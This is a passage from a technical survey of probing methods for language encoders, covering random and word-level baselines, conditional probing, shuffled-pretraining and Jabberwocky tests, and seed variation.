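| Emotions | 3 of 6 |
| Imagined movements | 2 of 5 |
| Brain responses to a rare event | 1 of 6 |

Pretrained models sometimes scored higher than the same models with random weights, and sometimes lower. On sleep stages, pretraining raised CBraMod's score from 0.461 to 0.596. On imagined movements, where guessing gives 0.25, EEGPT scored 0.278 after pretraining and 0.379 with random weights.

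The ties on emotion are weak evidence about pretraining because all the scores were low. The best pretrained model reached 0.168, while a simple probe on the strength of five frequency bands got about 0.12 with shuffled labels. A linear probe could recover little information about emotion from either the pretrained or the random networks. The sleep results are more informative because three random networks scored between 0.58 and 0.60 on a five-way task, higher than their pretrained versions. However, Jeon and colleagues note that their inputs only partly matched the pretraining format. CBraMod, for example, was pretrained on 30-second windows but received 5-second ones, so some pretrained models may have been at a disadvantage.

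They also measured how much the baseline varies, using two independent random initializations for each of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The two scores differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most. The largest difference came from the model LaBraM, tested on only four subjects from a dataset of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. A gap of 0.02 between a pretrained network and one randomly initialized copy could therefore easily change sign with another initialization.

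Using only one random copy of a model as the baseline is less of a problem when the gap is large. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for dimensions in language models' activations that track particular features, and compared each of three models with one random copy. The trained models had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random copies between 0.60 and 0.68, where chance was 0.50. Each trained model scored at least 0.16 higher than its random copy. But one copy per model can't show how much scores vary between random copies, and 11 of 175 features in the random copy of Mistral 7B passed the study's 0.75 threshold for a discoverable feature.

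Reducing the number of labels separated trained from random networks for Zhang and Bowman, but not for Jeon and colleagues. With 10 percent of the training data, pretraining's advantage grew by more than 0.02 in only 5 of Jeon and colleagues' 18 cases, and in 3 of those 5 the pretrained network was still no better than the random one. This may be because a probe on random LSTM states can use a large training set to memorise words and their combinations, whereas EEG has no vocabulary and no two stretches of brain activity are identical, so extra labels may help a probe on a random EEG network less. The pretrained networks may also have learned little that is relevant to these tasks.

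### Equal scores by different routes

A trained encoder may have learned a property even if an untrained one gets the same score, as Hewitt and Liang argued for ELMo's second layer. In Zhang and Bowman's tables, a skip-thought encoder trained on 15 million sentences scored 93.8 percent on part-of-speech tags with all the labels, the same as the untrained LSTM. With 1 percent of the labels, it scored 85.4 percent and the untrained LSTM 74.5. The skip-thought encoder had made parts of speech easier to learn from a few examples, while the untrained LSTM matched it with all the labels because it gave the probe better access to the neighbouring words.

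The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores is a poor measure of how much the encoder learned, because training can also remove information that a random network preserves. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, training on translation made it much harder to tell which words a sentence contained, but raised accuracy on the sentence's main grammatical parts from 71.8 to 81.9 percent. If a probe loses 5 points because it can no longer recognise the neighbouring words, and gains 5 because the encoder now groups words by grammatical category, the difference is zero even though training changed the encoder.

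A lead over the untrained encoder is ambiguous too, because training can make words easier to identify. The MLP that learned far more random labels from GPT-2 than from its untrained copy could also have recognised words and memorised their real tags. Its 46-point lead on real tags therefore combines whatever GPT-2 learned about grammar with easier word recognition.

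## Word-level and input-layer baselines

A word-level baseline predicts a property from each word without using the rest of the sentence. On the Penn Treebank, assigning each word its most frequent tag gets 89.9 percent of the part-of-speech tags right, so most of a typical tagging score could come from the word alone. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can be a misleading measure of what an encoder adds, because a layer can get a negative score even when it contains exactly the information that the word lacks.

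### What each baseline lets through

The lookup table is the simplest of these baselines and uses only the identity of the word. Static word vectors contain more information. GloVe, for example, learns one vector per word type from how often words occur near each other, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. A probe can then tag a word it has rarely or never seen by its similarity to other words. This helps when labels are scarce. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* reports that, with 1 percent of the labels, a probe on the word vectors of its largest language model tagged 89.7 percent of words correctly, about 8 points more than the lookup table and 10 more than a probe on random word vectors. With all the labels, the three scores were within a point of each other, because the probe could memorise nearly every word it needed.

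fastText builds a word's vector partly from the strings of characters inside it, so it also lets through prefixes and endings. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026), a study of how BERT-like models represent an Italian construction, uses fastText as its baseline instead of GloVe because Italian marks so much grammar in its word endings. If a contextual encoder beats GloVe on such a task, it may only be reading spelling that GloVe cannot see.

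An encoder's own input layer is usually the best-matched baseline, since it has the same vocabulary and comes from the same training. Its vectors usually carry spelling cues too, whether the layer reads characters, as ELMo's does, or stores a vector for each word fragment, as BERT's and GPT's do. BERT also adds a vector for the word's position, so the baseline includes position only if the researcher takes the vectors after this step.

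An input-layer baseline may not control for token position, which can matter a great deal. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses probes to predict how many more tokens a language model will write. On Qwen3-4B, a probe on the input layer did far worse than a probe on all the layers together, which shows that the signal does not come from the current token alone. But Qwen models add position information only in their attention layers, so this comparison does not rule out that the all-layer probe relies partly on how much the model has already written.

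Another baseline runs the entire encoder on a single word. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) uses this to check its probes for word meaning, and reports much lower scores than with full sentences. The probe can use anything the network computes from the word alone, including in its deeper layers. But language models rarely see isolated words in training, so they may process them badly for reasons unrelated to the missing context.

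### Tags and supertags

The lookup table's accuracy drops to 71.6 percent on supertags, which come from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). In "she was running the office", the supertag of "running" is (S\NP)/NP, which means that the word needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to make a sentence. In "she was running", which has no object, the supertag is S\NP. The part-of-speech tag is the same in both sentences because "running" is a present participle in each.

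Many supertag decisions therefore depend on the rest of the sentence, so an encoder has more room to improve on a word-level baseline. Zhang and Bowman's best language model raised accuracy by 7.0 points on tags and 21.5 points on supertags. Supertags are a better test of whether an encoder represents context, because a probe that ignores context has limited accuracy on them.

The lookup table treats all words outside a vocabulary of 50,000 as one unknown word, though the spelling of such a word often reveals its tag. Voita and Titov's MLP on ELMo's input layer beat the table by almost 4 points without seeing any other word in the sentence. If a probe beats the table by a few points, its lead may therefore come from spelling rather than context.

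### The 2019 results by task

Tenney and colleagues made the first broad comparison of this kind. For each encoder, they trained the same probe on the full encoder and on its context-independent word vectors, which served as a lexical baseline. The table gives F1 scores for ELMo and the larger version of BERT.

| Task | ELMo: input layer | ELMo: full | BERT: input layer | BERT: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
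| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Grammatical relation to parent | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Type of named entity | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic role | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (same person or thing) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Properties of participants in an event | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relation between two entities | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |
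| Difficult pronouns | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |

ELMo gained only 6.3 points on part of speech, but this removed 66 percent of the baseline's errors. It removed about 24 percent of the errors on the properties of participants, such as whether someone was aware of what happened. Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helped these encoders mostly with syntax and much less with meaning. BERT is a partial exception on coreference, where it removed about 65 percent of the baseline's errors. The gain on the relation task is also large, but much of it is possible with little understanding of the sentence, because a word such as "caused" often reveals the relation. Adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to the baseline recovered more than 70 percent of ELMo's gain.

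These gains depend on the baseline as well as the encoder, so they cannot be used to rank encoders. CoVe, an older encoder trained on translation, takes GloVe vectors as its input. In identifying types of phrase, it gained 25.4 points over GloVe, while ELMo gained 15.4 over its own input layer. Yet the full ELMo scored higher, at 84.6 compared with 81.6 for the full CoVe. CoVe's gain is larger because its baseline is weaker. GloVe scored only 56.1, probably because it has no access to spelling, while ELMo's input layer can use word endings.

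Tenney and colleagues also tried a baseline between the single word and the full sentence. They added a convolutional layer on top of ELMo's word vectors so that the probe could combine each word with its neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, this closed 72 percent of the average gap between the word vectors and the full ELMo, and with two it closed 79 percent. For labelling phrase types, two neighbours on each side were enough to match ELMo. The result shows how much of ELMo's lead over the word-level baseline a probe could get from a few neighbours. It does not show that ELMo itself uses only nearby words, because the probe learns the convolutional layer from its own labels.

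### Why subtraction can mislead

Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens. For 900 of them, the word alone determines the tag. The other 100 are occurrences of words like "play", half of them nouns and half verbs. A word-level baseline tags all 900 correctly and guesses half of the other 100 correctly, for an accuracy of 95 percent.

A deep layer could lose the identity of the word and contain only a single number, which is 1 if an ambiguous word is used as a verb, −1 if it is used as a noun and 0 for every other token. A probe on this layer tags all 100 ambiguous tokens correctly. For the other 900, it can only give the most common tag among them. If 13 percent have that tag, the probe gets another 117 right, and its overall accuracy is 21.7 percent.

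Subtracting the baseline gives this layer a score of −73.3 points, even though the layer contains all the information the baseline lacks. A probe that receives both the word and the layer's number labels all 1,000 tokens correctly. The score is negative because the layer has dropped information that the baseline already supplies.

Real layers are less extreme, but some score below the word lookup table. Zhang and Bowman trained an LSTM on 63 million sentences to reproduce its input. A probe on its second layer scored 70.2 percent on part-of-speech tags, almost 20 points below the lookup table, and 70.5 percent on supertags, only 1.1 points below. If the layer held only a blurred copy of the word, its probe should have done much worse on supertags than on part-of-speech tags, as the lookup table does. The nearly equal scores suggest that the layer contains a good deal of information about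 context, which the part-of-speech score alone does not show.

Newer models also commonly lose word identity in deeper layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, for each word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the base form with 80 to 100 percent accuracy in early layers and did worse with depth, while accuracy on inflection stayed near 90 to 100 percent in all layers. In Turkish, accuracy on the base form fell from about 95 to 25 percent. There are far more base forms than inflections, and Li and Subramani note that task difficulty could explain part of the decline. Even so, a deep layer may well look poor next to the input layer simply because the word is no longer easy to identify from it.

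### Conditional probing

Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues used to compare ELMo's layers, avoids this penalty. If *B* is the baseline vector and *h* the representation, the score is the difference in performance between a probe on the two joined end to end and a probe on *B* joined with zeros:

Perf([*B*; *h*]) − Perf([*B*; 0])

The zeros carry no information and only keep the two inputs the same length. Both probes have *B*, so the representation only has to supply what *B* lacks. In the example, the first probe scores 100 percent and the second 95, so the layer's score is 5 points, the most any representation could add to the word alone.

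The method rests on the idea of usable information, which Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2020 and called V-information. V stands for the family of functions that the probe may use, such as all linear functions followed by a softmax. Given some inputs *C*, the uncertainty that remains about a label *Y* is the lowest average surprise that any function in the family can reach:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *C*) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*(*C*)(*Y*)]

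Here *f*(*C*)(*Y*) is the probability that the function gives to the correct label, and "inf" is the lowest value that the functions can reach or approach. The usable information that *h* adds to *B* is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

*I*ᵥ(*h* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *h*)

In the example, the word leaves one bit of uncertainty about each of the 100 ambiguous tokens, an average of 0.1 bits per token over the whole test set. The word and the layer together leave none, so the layer adds 0.1 bits per token.

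If the probe family includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, which no layer can increase. If the family is limited, a layer can increase usable information by putting the sentence into a form the probe can decode, much as decrypting a document makes it readable to someone without the key.

### Which properties stay accessible in deep layers

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with 12 layers above the input layer. They used linear probes on five properties, with the input layer as the baseline. Their tables give the following gains, in bits:

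| Property | Subtraction: best layer | Subtraction: last layer | Conditional: best layer | Conditional: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.212 | 0.162 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Grammatical relation to parent | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

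Subtracting the baseline suggests that, between the fourth layer and the last, RoBERTa loses a fifth of what it adds about the 17 part-of-speech tags. With conditional probing, the last layer has about 4 percent less than the best one. Most of the apparent decline came from the word becoming harder to identify, while part-of-speech information that depends on context stayed available through the last layer. For grammatical relations, conditional probing reduces the measured decline less, from 14 percent to 10 percent.

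The two methods give nearly the same curve for named entities and sentiment. With both, sentiment information peaks in the seventh layer, and more than half of the gain is gone by the last layer. Losing access to individual words therefore does not explain every decline in the deep layers.

These differences in bits correspond to small differences in accuracy. On the 17 tags, a probe reaches 90.8 percent accuracy with the input layer alone, 96.9 percent with the last layer alone, and 97.5 percent with both. The correction matters when a study ranks layers by fractions of a point, as many early studies did.

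### What a conditional gain can include

A conditional gain does not always come from context, because a linear probe may miss much of the information in the baseline. Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, probed the fixed word vectors of a Czech translation encoder for part of speech. With 30,000 training sentences, an MLP was 98.4 percent accurate on one group of words that occurred in training, and a linear probe was 93.5 percent accurate. If a layer only applied the MLP's hidden layer to each word separately, it would add nothing from the sentence, yet a linear probe would show a conditional gain. A researcher can guard against this by using as the baseline either a table of word identities or the same layer's output for the word in isolation.

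The subtraction that Hewitt and colleagues criticise also occurs in information-theoretic work. Pimentel and colleagues use control functions, which reduce a representation to something like word identity. In practice, this means training two separate probes and taking the difference between their scores.

In 2026, Garg applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Its activations seem to track which squares hold black discs, white discs or none. The baseline described where each player had placed discs but left out the discs that later changed colour. A linear probe was 76.8 percent accurate on this baseline and 74.5 percent accurate on the activations. These scores alone don't show whether the activations contain nothing new or, like the layer in the worked example, contain something new but have lost part of the baseline.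 The combined probe was 76.7 percent accurate, 0.1 points lower than the baseline alone, so a linear probe gets nothing from the activations beyond the placements.

When the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, the baseline scores 80.8 percent and the combined probe 98.9 percent, a gain of about 18 points. Converting between the two sets of labels requires only knowing whose turn it is, but it means swapping the two colours on every other move, which a linear probe cannot do. A nonlinear probe on the activations reached 89 percent on the black and white labels. The linear probe's gain of −0.1 points on those labels therefore does not show that the model fails to represent the discs that changed colour.

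Garg also objects that a conditional gain comes with no maximum to compare it with. For the small transformers that combine the results of several studies, the gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on unfamiliar data. But the most that a linear probe on the full input could add to the baseline fell by about as much, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the drop in gain, like the drop in raw probe scores, does not show that the representation got worse. Conditional gains measured on the same dataset, such as those for RoBERTa's layers, avoid this problem because the maximum is the same for every layer.

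### Testing on words that never occurred in training

Researchers can also keep a probe from relying on memory by excluding all test words from the training data, as Datta and colleagues did. Bisazza and Tump (2018) had already used such a split in *The Lazy Encoder*, for encoders that translate French into Italian, German or English. They first gave a random half of the vocabulary one label and the rest a second label, much as Hewitt and Liang did with more labels a year later. A linear probe predicted these meaningless labels from the encoder's word vectors with 86 percent accuracy, and a nonlinear probe did so with 98 percent.

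Bisazza and Tump therefore split the 30,000 word types into two random halves, trained probes on tokens from one half and tested them on tokens from the other, repeating this with five different splits. For verb tense, and for the number and gender of nouns and adjectives, probes on the word vectors now did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Probes on the encoder's last LSTM layer did clearly better. Bisazza and Tump concluded that these encoders capture such features only in context.

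The split prevents a probe from recalling the label of a test word, but the probe can still memorise the words that appear next to it. In "les arbres" (the trees), the LSTM's state for "arbres" contains a trace of the plural article "les", so a probe can recognise a new noun as plural even if the encoder never learned anything about number. There is evidence that training mattered for gender. All three encoders read the same French text, but accuracy on French gender was highest when the target language was Italian, which has similar genders, and lowest when it was English. When Bisazza and Tump removed gender marking from the Italian translations, accuracy fell sharply. If the probe had only memorised articles, its accuracy would not have depended on the target language.

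Rosa and colleagues point out that a split by word also leaks information, because the test words remain in the training sentences, where they can affect their neighbours' vectors. Their method splits the training sentences into two halves and trains the probe on only one. It then compares the probe's accuracy on "seen" test words, which occur only in the half used for training, with its accuracy on "unseen" test words, which occur only in the other half. Chance decides which group a rare word falls into, so the groups should be equally difficult, and any gap in accuracy measures memorisation.

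| Part-of-speech probe, 30,000 training sentences | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, word vectors | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| MLP, word vectors | 98.4 | 94.2 |
| Linear, encoder output | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| MLP, encoder output | 97.7 | 96.1 |

With only 50 training sentences, the gap was 24.1 points for the linear probe on word vectors and 3.3 points for the linear probe on the encoder's output. The latter gap vanished with 30,000 sentences. This seems to conflict with Hewitt and Liang's finding that even a linear probe on ELMo could learn random labels for most of the text, but the two results involve different encoders, languages and words. A word that occurs in *n* training sentences has about a (1/2)ⁿ chance of being unseen, or roughly one in a thousand for ten sentences, so the comparison consists almost entirely of rare words. The random labels that ELMo's probe learned belonged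 mostly to common words. Function words such as "the" can hardly ever be test words in a design like this, because too few sentences lack them.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a new word. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes the vectors that Pythia models use to predict the next token, to test which ones belong to a category of meaning. A random split of the vocabulary can put "dog" in the training set and "Dog", or "dog" with a space in front, in the test set. The study therefore repeats its analysis with all forms of a word on the same side of the split. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) does the same for relations between two words. If the training set contains "body" and "leg" as a whole and its part, then neither "bodies" nor "legs" can occur in the test set. Pairs with one word on each side must be discarded. If words were assigned at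 random to five equal groups, about a third of all pairs would be lost each time one group served as the test set.

High accuracy on unseen words does not show that the encoder used the sentence. In Rosa and colleagues' experiment, an MLP correctly tagged 94.2 percent of the unseen words using word vectors that contain no context.

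## Tests that shuffle word order

The words of a sentence carry more information together than individually, because a probe can often predict how they relate from which words occur together, regardless of their order. Researchers use two tests to find out how much a syntactic probe depends on word order. Input shuffling feeds scrambled sentences to an encoder trained on ordinary text. Shuffled pretraining trains a new encoder on scrambled text and then probes it, usually on ordinary sentences. Both tests keep the correct labels, unlike label shuffling.

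If a syntactic probe keeps its score on scrambled input, that score did not depend on word order. A lower score may mean that the probe relied on word order, or it may mean that the encoder handles scrambled text badly because its training data contained none.

Shuffled pretraining tests whether the encoder had to see ordinary word order in training. If an encoder trained on scrambled text gives the same score as one trained on ordinary text, the score is no evidence that ordinary text taught the encoder syntax. The task may still require word order. The probe's training sentences are in their normal order and the encoder receives each word's position, so the probe can learn about order from its labels.

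### How much of a parse the words give away

The parse of "the chef chopped the onion" has four links. Each "the" attaches to its noun, and both nouns attach to "chopped". Someone who sees only the scrambled version, "onion the chopped the chef", can still tell that both nouns attach to the verb "chopped" and that each noun takes one "the", but not which "the" belongs to which noun. A guess gets both of the links between "the" and a noun right or both wrong, so on average they recover three of the four links.

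A tree over *n* words contains *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a tree drawn at random contains any given pair with probability 2/*n*. For five words, random guessing therefore finds 40 percent of the links on average, much less than the 75 percent found by knowing the words.

The words of a sentence also suggest which noun is the subject. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, showed people the words of simple English and Russian clauses without their order, and the participants successfully guessed the subject. Guessing this way would wrongly make the chef the subject of "the onion chopped the chef". But many parsing probes would not register the mistake, because they predict only which words are linked, and the links are in the same places as in "the chef chopped the onion".

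### Scrambled input for a trained encoder

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained small MLP probes to tell subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2. They then tested the probes on pairs of sentences that were identical except that the subject and object were swapped. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns accurately in both versions, so those layers must represent something about word order. In the early layers, the probes mostly classified each noun by its usual role, and were often wrong when a noun had an unusual one. Average accuracy doesn't show this, because most nouns in ordinary text have their usual role.

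They also trained and tested new probes on sentences scrambled so that no word moved more than two places. Accuracy fell close to chance for nouns in unusual roles but held steady for nouns in their usual roles. A probe's average score can therefore stay high after scrambling even when the encoder uses word order in the cases that require it.

Good results on scrambled input can also come from restoring the word order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a pretrained language model to search for the most likely order of a sentence's words. Scrambling lowered scores on nearly all the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, but the drop was small or absent when the words were put in the order the search found. An encoder might do some of this reordering internally.

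Probes can predict some syntactic-sounding properties without word order. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) used probes to predict the grammatical features of languages from the neurons of two models. In both models, the scores were very similar for neurons active only on ordinary text and neurons active only on shuffled text. A language's features are the same in all its sentences, so a probe can predict them by identifying the language from its words.

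### Pretraining on scrambled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained RoBERTa encoders with 12 layers and 125 million weights on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. In the harshest version, they shuffled each sentence so that no word kept its place. In milder versions, they kept random runs of two, three or four neighbouring words together while shuffling. With runs of two, "the chef chopped the onion" could become "chopped the onion the chef". As a baseline, they drew words at random according to their frequency, which also destroys information about which words occur together. They trained each version three times.

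They then probed the encoders on ordinary sentences. Their parsing probes predicted each word's parent in the Penn Treebank, using separate parts for a word's role as parent and as child. They also used the ten sentence-level tasks of Conneau and colleagues, and tests of verb agreement that need no probe. In these tests, the encoder has to give the correct form of a hidden verb a higher probability than the incorrect form, such as "are" rather than "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are here", so guessing scores 50 percent.

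| Test | Ordinary text | Shuffled runs of four | Shuffled runs of two | Shuffled words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, linear probe | 66.5 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Parsing, MLP | 87.0 | 85.6 | 84.7 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Part of speech, linear probe | 93.1 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| Sentence's main grammatical parts | 78.3 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 36.0 | 40.1 | 41.4 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
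| Whether two adjacent words have been swapped | 81.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Verb agreement, no probe | 91.2 | 66.9 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

Shuffling runs of four words lowered the parsing probes' scores by at most 1.4 points, but it lowered scores on verb agreement by 24 points. A second set of agreement tests showed a similar gap. A third did not, but its scores varied so much between training runs that the result is weak evidence.

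Sinha and colleagues concluded that learned probes may not meaningfully separate encoders trained on ordinary text from those trained on scrambled text, and that tests without a probe detect syntactic failures that learned probes miss. They also fine-tuned the encoders, training all the weights further on a particular task. On GLUE and a related paraphrase test, the encoder trained on shuffled words scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the ordinary one. They inferred that this kind of pretraining succeeds mostly because encoders learn which words occur together, and much less because they learn grammar.

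The random-word encoder complicates that explanation for parsing. Its training data carried no information about which words occur together, yet its parsing scores matched those of the encoder trained on shuffled words. Most of what the parsing probes achieved on shuffled pretraining must therefore come from the words themselves, their positions and the probe's own learning. The probe's own learning is a plausible source because a more elaborate parser that Sinha and colleagues tried scored 95.4 percent with the ordinary encoder and 95.8 percent with the random-word encoder. They suspect that the parser did most of the learning. Co-occurrence mattered more for identifying a sentence's main grammatical parts, where the encoder trained on shuffled words scored 9 points higher than the random-word encoder.

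Tree-depth scores were higher after pretraining on shuffled words than after ordinary pretraining, but this difference may not reflect syntax either. The sentence-level probes read only the last layer. From that layer, a probe could identify which of about 1,000 words a sentence contained with 64.0 percent accuracy after shuffled pretraining, but only 31.8 percent after ordinary pretraining. The ordinary encoder may have scored lower on depth because its last layer had lost more information about the words.

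### Word order that survives shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the scrambled text still contained information about word order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into the fragments that RoBERTa reads. If "unhelpful" is split into "un", "help" and "ful", the fragments stay together and in order wherever the word ends up. The encoder can therefore learn that neighbouring positions belong together.

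Shuffled short sentences also retain some information about the original word order. Only two shuffles of "the children play" move every word, "children play the" and "play the children", and each preserves one of the original pairs of neighbouring words.

To test these explanations, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small RoBERTa models on 100,000 sentences and examined the vectors the models learned for each position. If positions carried no information during training, the vectors for nearby positions should be no more alike than those for distant ones. When they shuffled whole words, nearby positions had clearly more similar vectors. When they shuffled the fragments instead, this pattern weakened but did not vanish. They attributed the remaining pattern to sentence length, since some words are more common in short sentences and so give some information about where a sentence ends. To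 check this, they generated text by drawing words at random. The pattern was absent when they drew all sentences from the same distribution, and it returned when they made different words common in short and long sentences.

They also probed Sinha and colleagues' original encoders for word order. A linear classifier received the vectors of two words from an ordinary sentence and predicted which came first. With 10,000 training examples, it was 80.4 percent accurate on the ordinary encoder, 71.8 percent on the one trained on shuffled words, and 50.2 percent on one trained without position vectors. This is weaker evidence that the encoder learned about order from shuffled text, because an untrained encoder might also pass on enough of its input position vectors for the classifier to succeed. The experiment did not include an untrained encoder.

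Another possible leak is the random seed. Sinha and colleagues used the same seed for every sentence, so sentences of the same length could all be reordered in the same way, and an encoder might learn that reordering as a rule. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how large models master "impossible" languages, including some with fixed reorderings of this kind. Sinha and colleagues had noticed the problem and trained another encoder with varying seeds. It scored similarly on most of the fine-tuning tasks, but Sinha and colleagues did not report probe results for it.

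Ravishankar and colleagues then looked for tasks that need word order even after fine-tuning. For example, in "Anna thanked Maria because she had helped her", the order of the names determines who "she" is. On WinoGrande, a set of such pronoun problems where guessing scores 50 percent, the ordinary encoder scored 62.9 percent and the one trained on shuffled words scored 55.7. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, the scores were 73.5 and 61.1. Pretraining on shuffled words lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points across six tasks of this kind. It lowered them by only 1.75 points on two other tasks, choosing a plausible cause or effect and answering questions about a paragraph.

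Sinha and colleagues' broad claim that word order hardly matters in pretraining therefore needs qualifying, because their encoders had some access to order and fine-tuning did not make up for the lost order on every task. Their conclusion about probes still holds. Order leaking into the scrambled text does not explain why a parsing probe scores 80 percent on an encoder trained on random words, or why parsing probes score almost the same on encoders that differ by 24 points on verb agreement.

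One problem with an overall parsing score is that it counts many easy links. Ravishankar and colleagues trained Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe on the same encoders and sorted its results by the distance between the linked words. The encoder trained on shuffled words came closest to the ordinary encoder on links between neighbouring words and did worse on longer links. Reporting scores by distance would make parsing probes more informative.

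### Jabberwocky sentences

A third test keeps the word order but removes the words' meaning. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that have the same endings. "The chef chopped the onion" might become "The brelk strinned the glafe". They called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The parse is unchanged, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do as well on them as on the original sentences.

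They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on both ordinary and Jabberwocky sentences. The perceptron probe, which learns to recover the links of the parse tree directly, recovered a share of links that was on average 15.4 percentage points lower on Jabberwocky sentences than on ordinary ones. On BERT, it still beat a baseline of fastText vectors with position information by 20.4 points.

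The structural probe instead predicts how many links separate each pair of words, and its score is the correlation between predicted and true distances. The baseline returns the most common links for a sentence of that length, whatever its words. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

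Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes rely partly on word meaning, and that the probes' scores on ordinary text should not count as evidence about syntax alone. But Jabberwocky text is also unlike anything the encoder or the probes were trained on. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes. They say a fair test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky text, but they had too few invented words to do this. Their setup may also lower the scores, because the probes read only the first fragment of any word the encoder splits. For "strinned", a probe could miss the "-ed" that marks it as a verb, unless the encoder has copied this information into the first fragment's vector.

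Later studies narrow down the explanation but do not settle it. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) replaced words with other real words that occur in the same grammatical contexts. Parsing scores still fell, more for left-to-right models than for models like BERT, so strange spelling is not the whole cause, though the combinations of words were still unusual. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a word's predictability has little or no effect on probe accuracy in its test sentences. This is some evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause, but invented words are a far more extreme case.

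### Reordered and artificial languages in 2025 and 2026

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) supports the case against taking parsing scores at face value. It reports that syntactic probe scores fail to explain how well models do on targeted tests of grammar. Sinha and colleagues found the same mismatch between parsing probes and verb agreement.

Most recent studies of altered languages measure how easily models learn them. They do not use probes, so they do not test whether a probe's score reflects what a model can learn. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) trained models on versions of English and Japanese with changed word orders. The models preferred the new orders far more often than chance, but usually learned the real orders better. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compared GPT-2's learning curves on nine languages with its curves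 on scrambled versions of them.

An artificial language can be designed so that words' meanings give no clues. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (2026) trained a small transformer on an invented grammar in which two classes of words differ only in their grammatical relations. The model's vectors formed groups that matched the classes. The study attributes this to the words' contexts, because a model trained on a control language gave a contrasting result. The study examined the groups in a two-dimensional plot, so it does not show how a probe would score on either model.

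In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) applied a structural probe to Sinha and colleagues' encoder trained on shuffled words. The probe recovered at most 9.3 percent of the links in the Penn Treebank from this encoder, compared with 81.5 percent from BERT. A random tree would recover about 8 percent for a 24-word sentence. If the result is right, a simple structural probe separates ordinary from scrambled pretraining far better than the parser-like probes did.

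But the score is surprisingly low. Ravishankar and colleagues could predict a word's position from the same encoder with a linear model (R² = 0.60). Because so many links join neighbours, even a rough ordering of the words should let a structural probe beat a random tree. Ravishankar and colleagues also found that shuffled pretraining reduced accuracy least on links between neighbours, while Vigneaux and colleagues found almost no effect of distance. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe per layer, so the result needs repeating, after checking that the encoder loaded correctly and that its vectors line up with the right words.

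## Variation across seeds, model runs and data splits

A probe's score can vary with the random seed used to train the probe or the encoder, and with the sample of labelled text. The researcher's claim determines which of these sources of variation they need to measure.

| Source of variation | What to repeat | Claims it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples | Train the probe with other seeds | Any claim based on a probe score |
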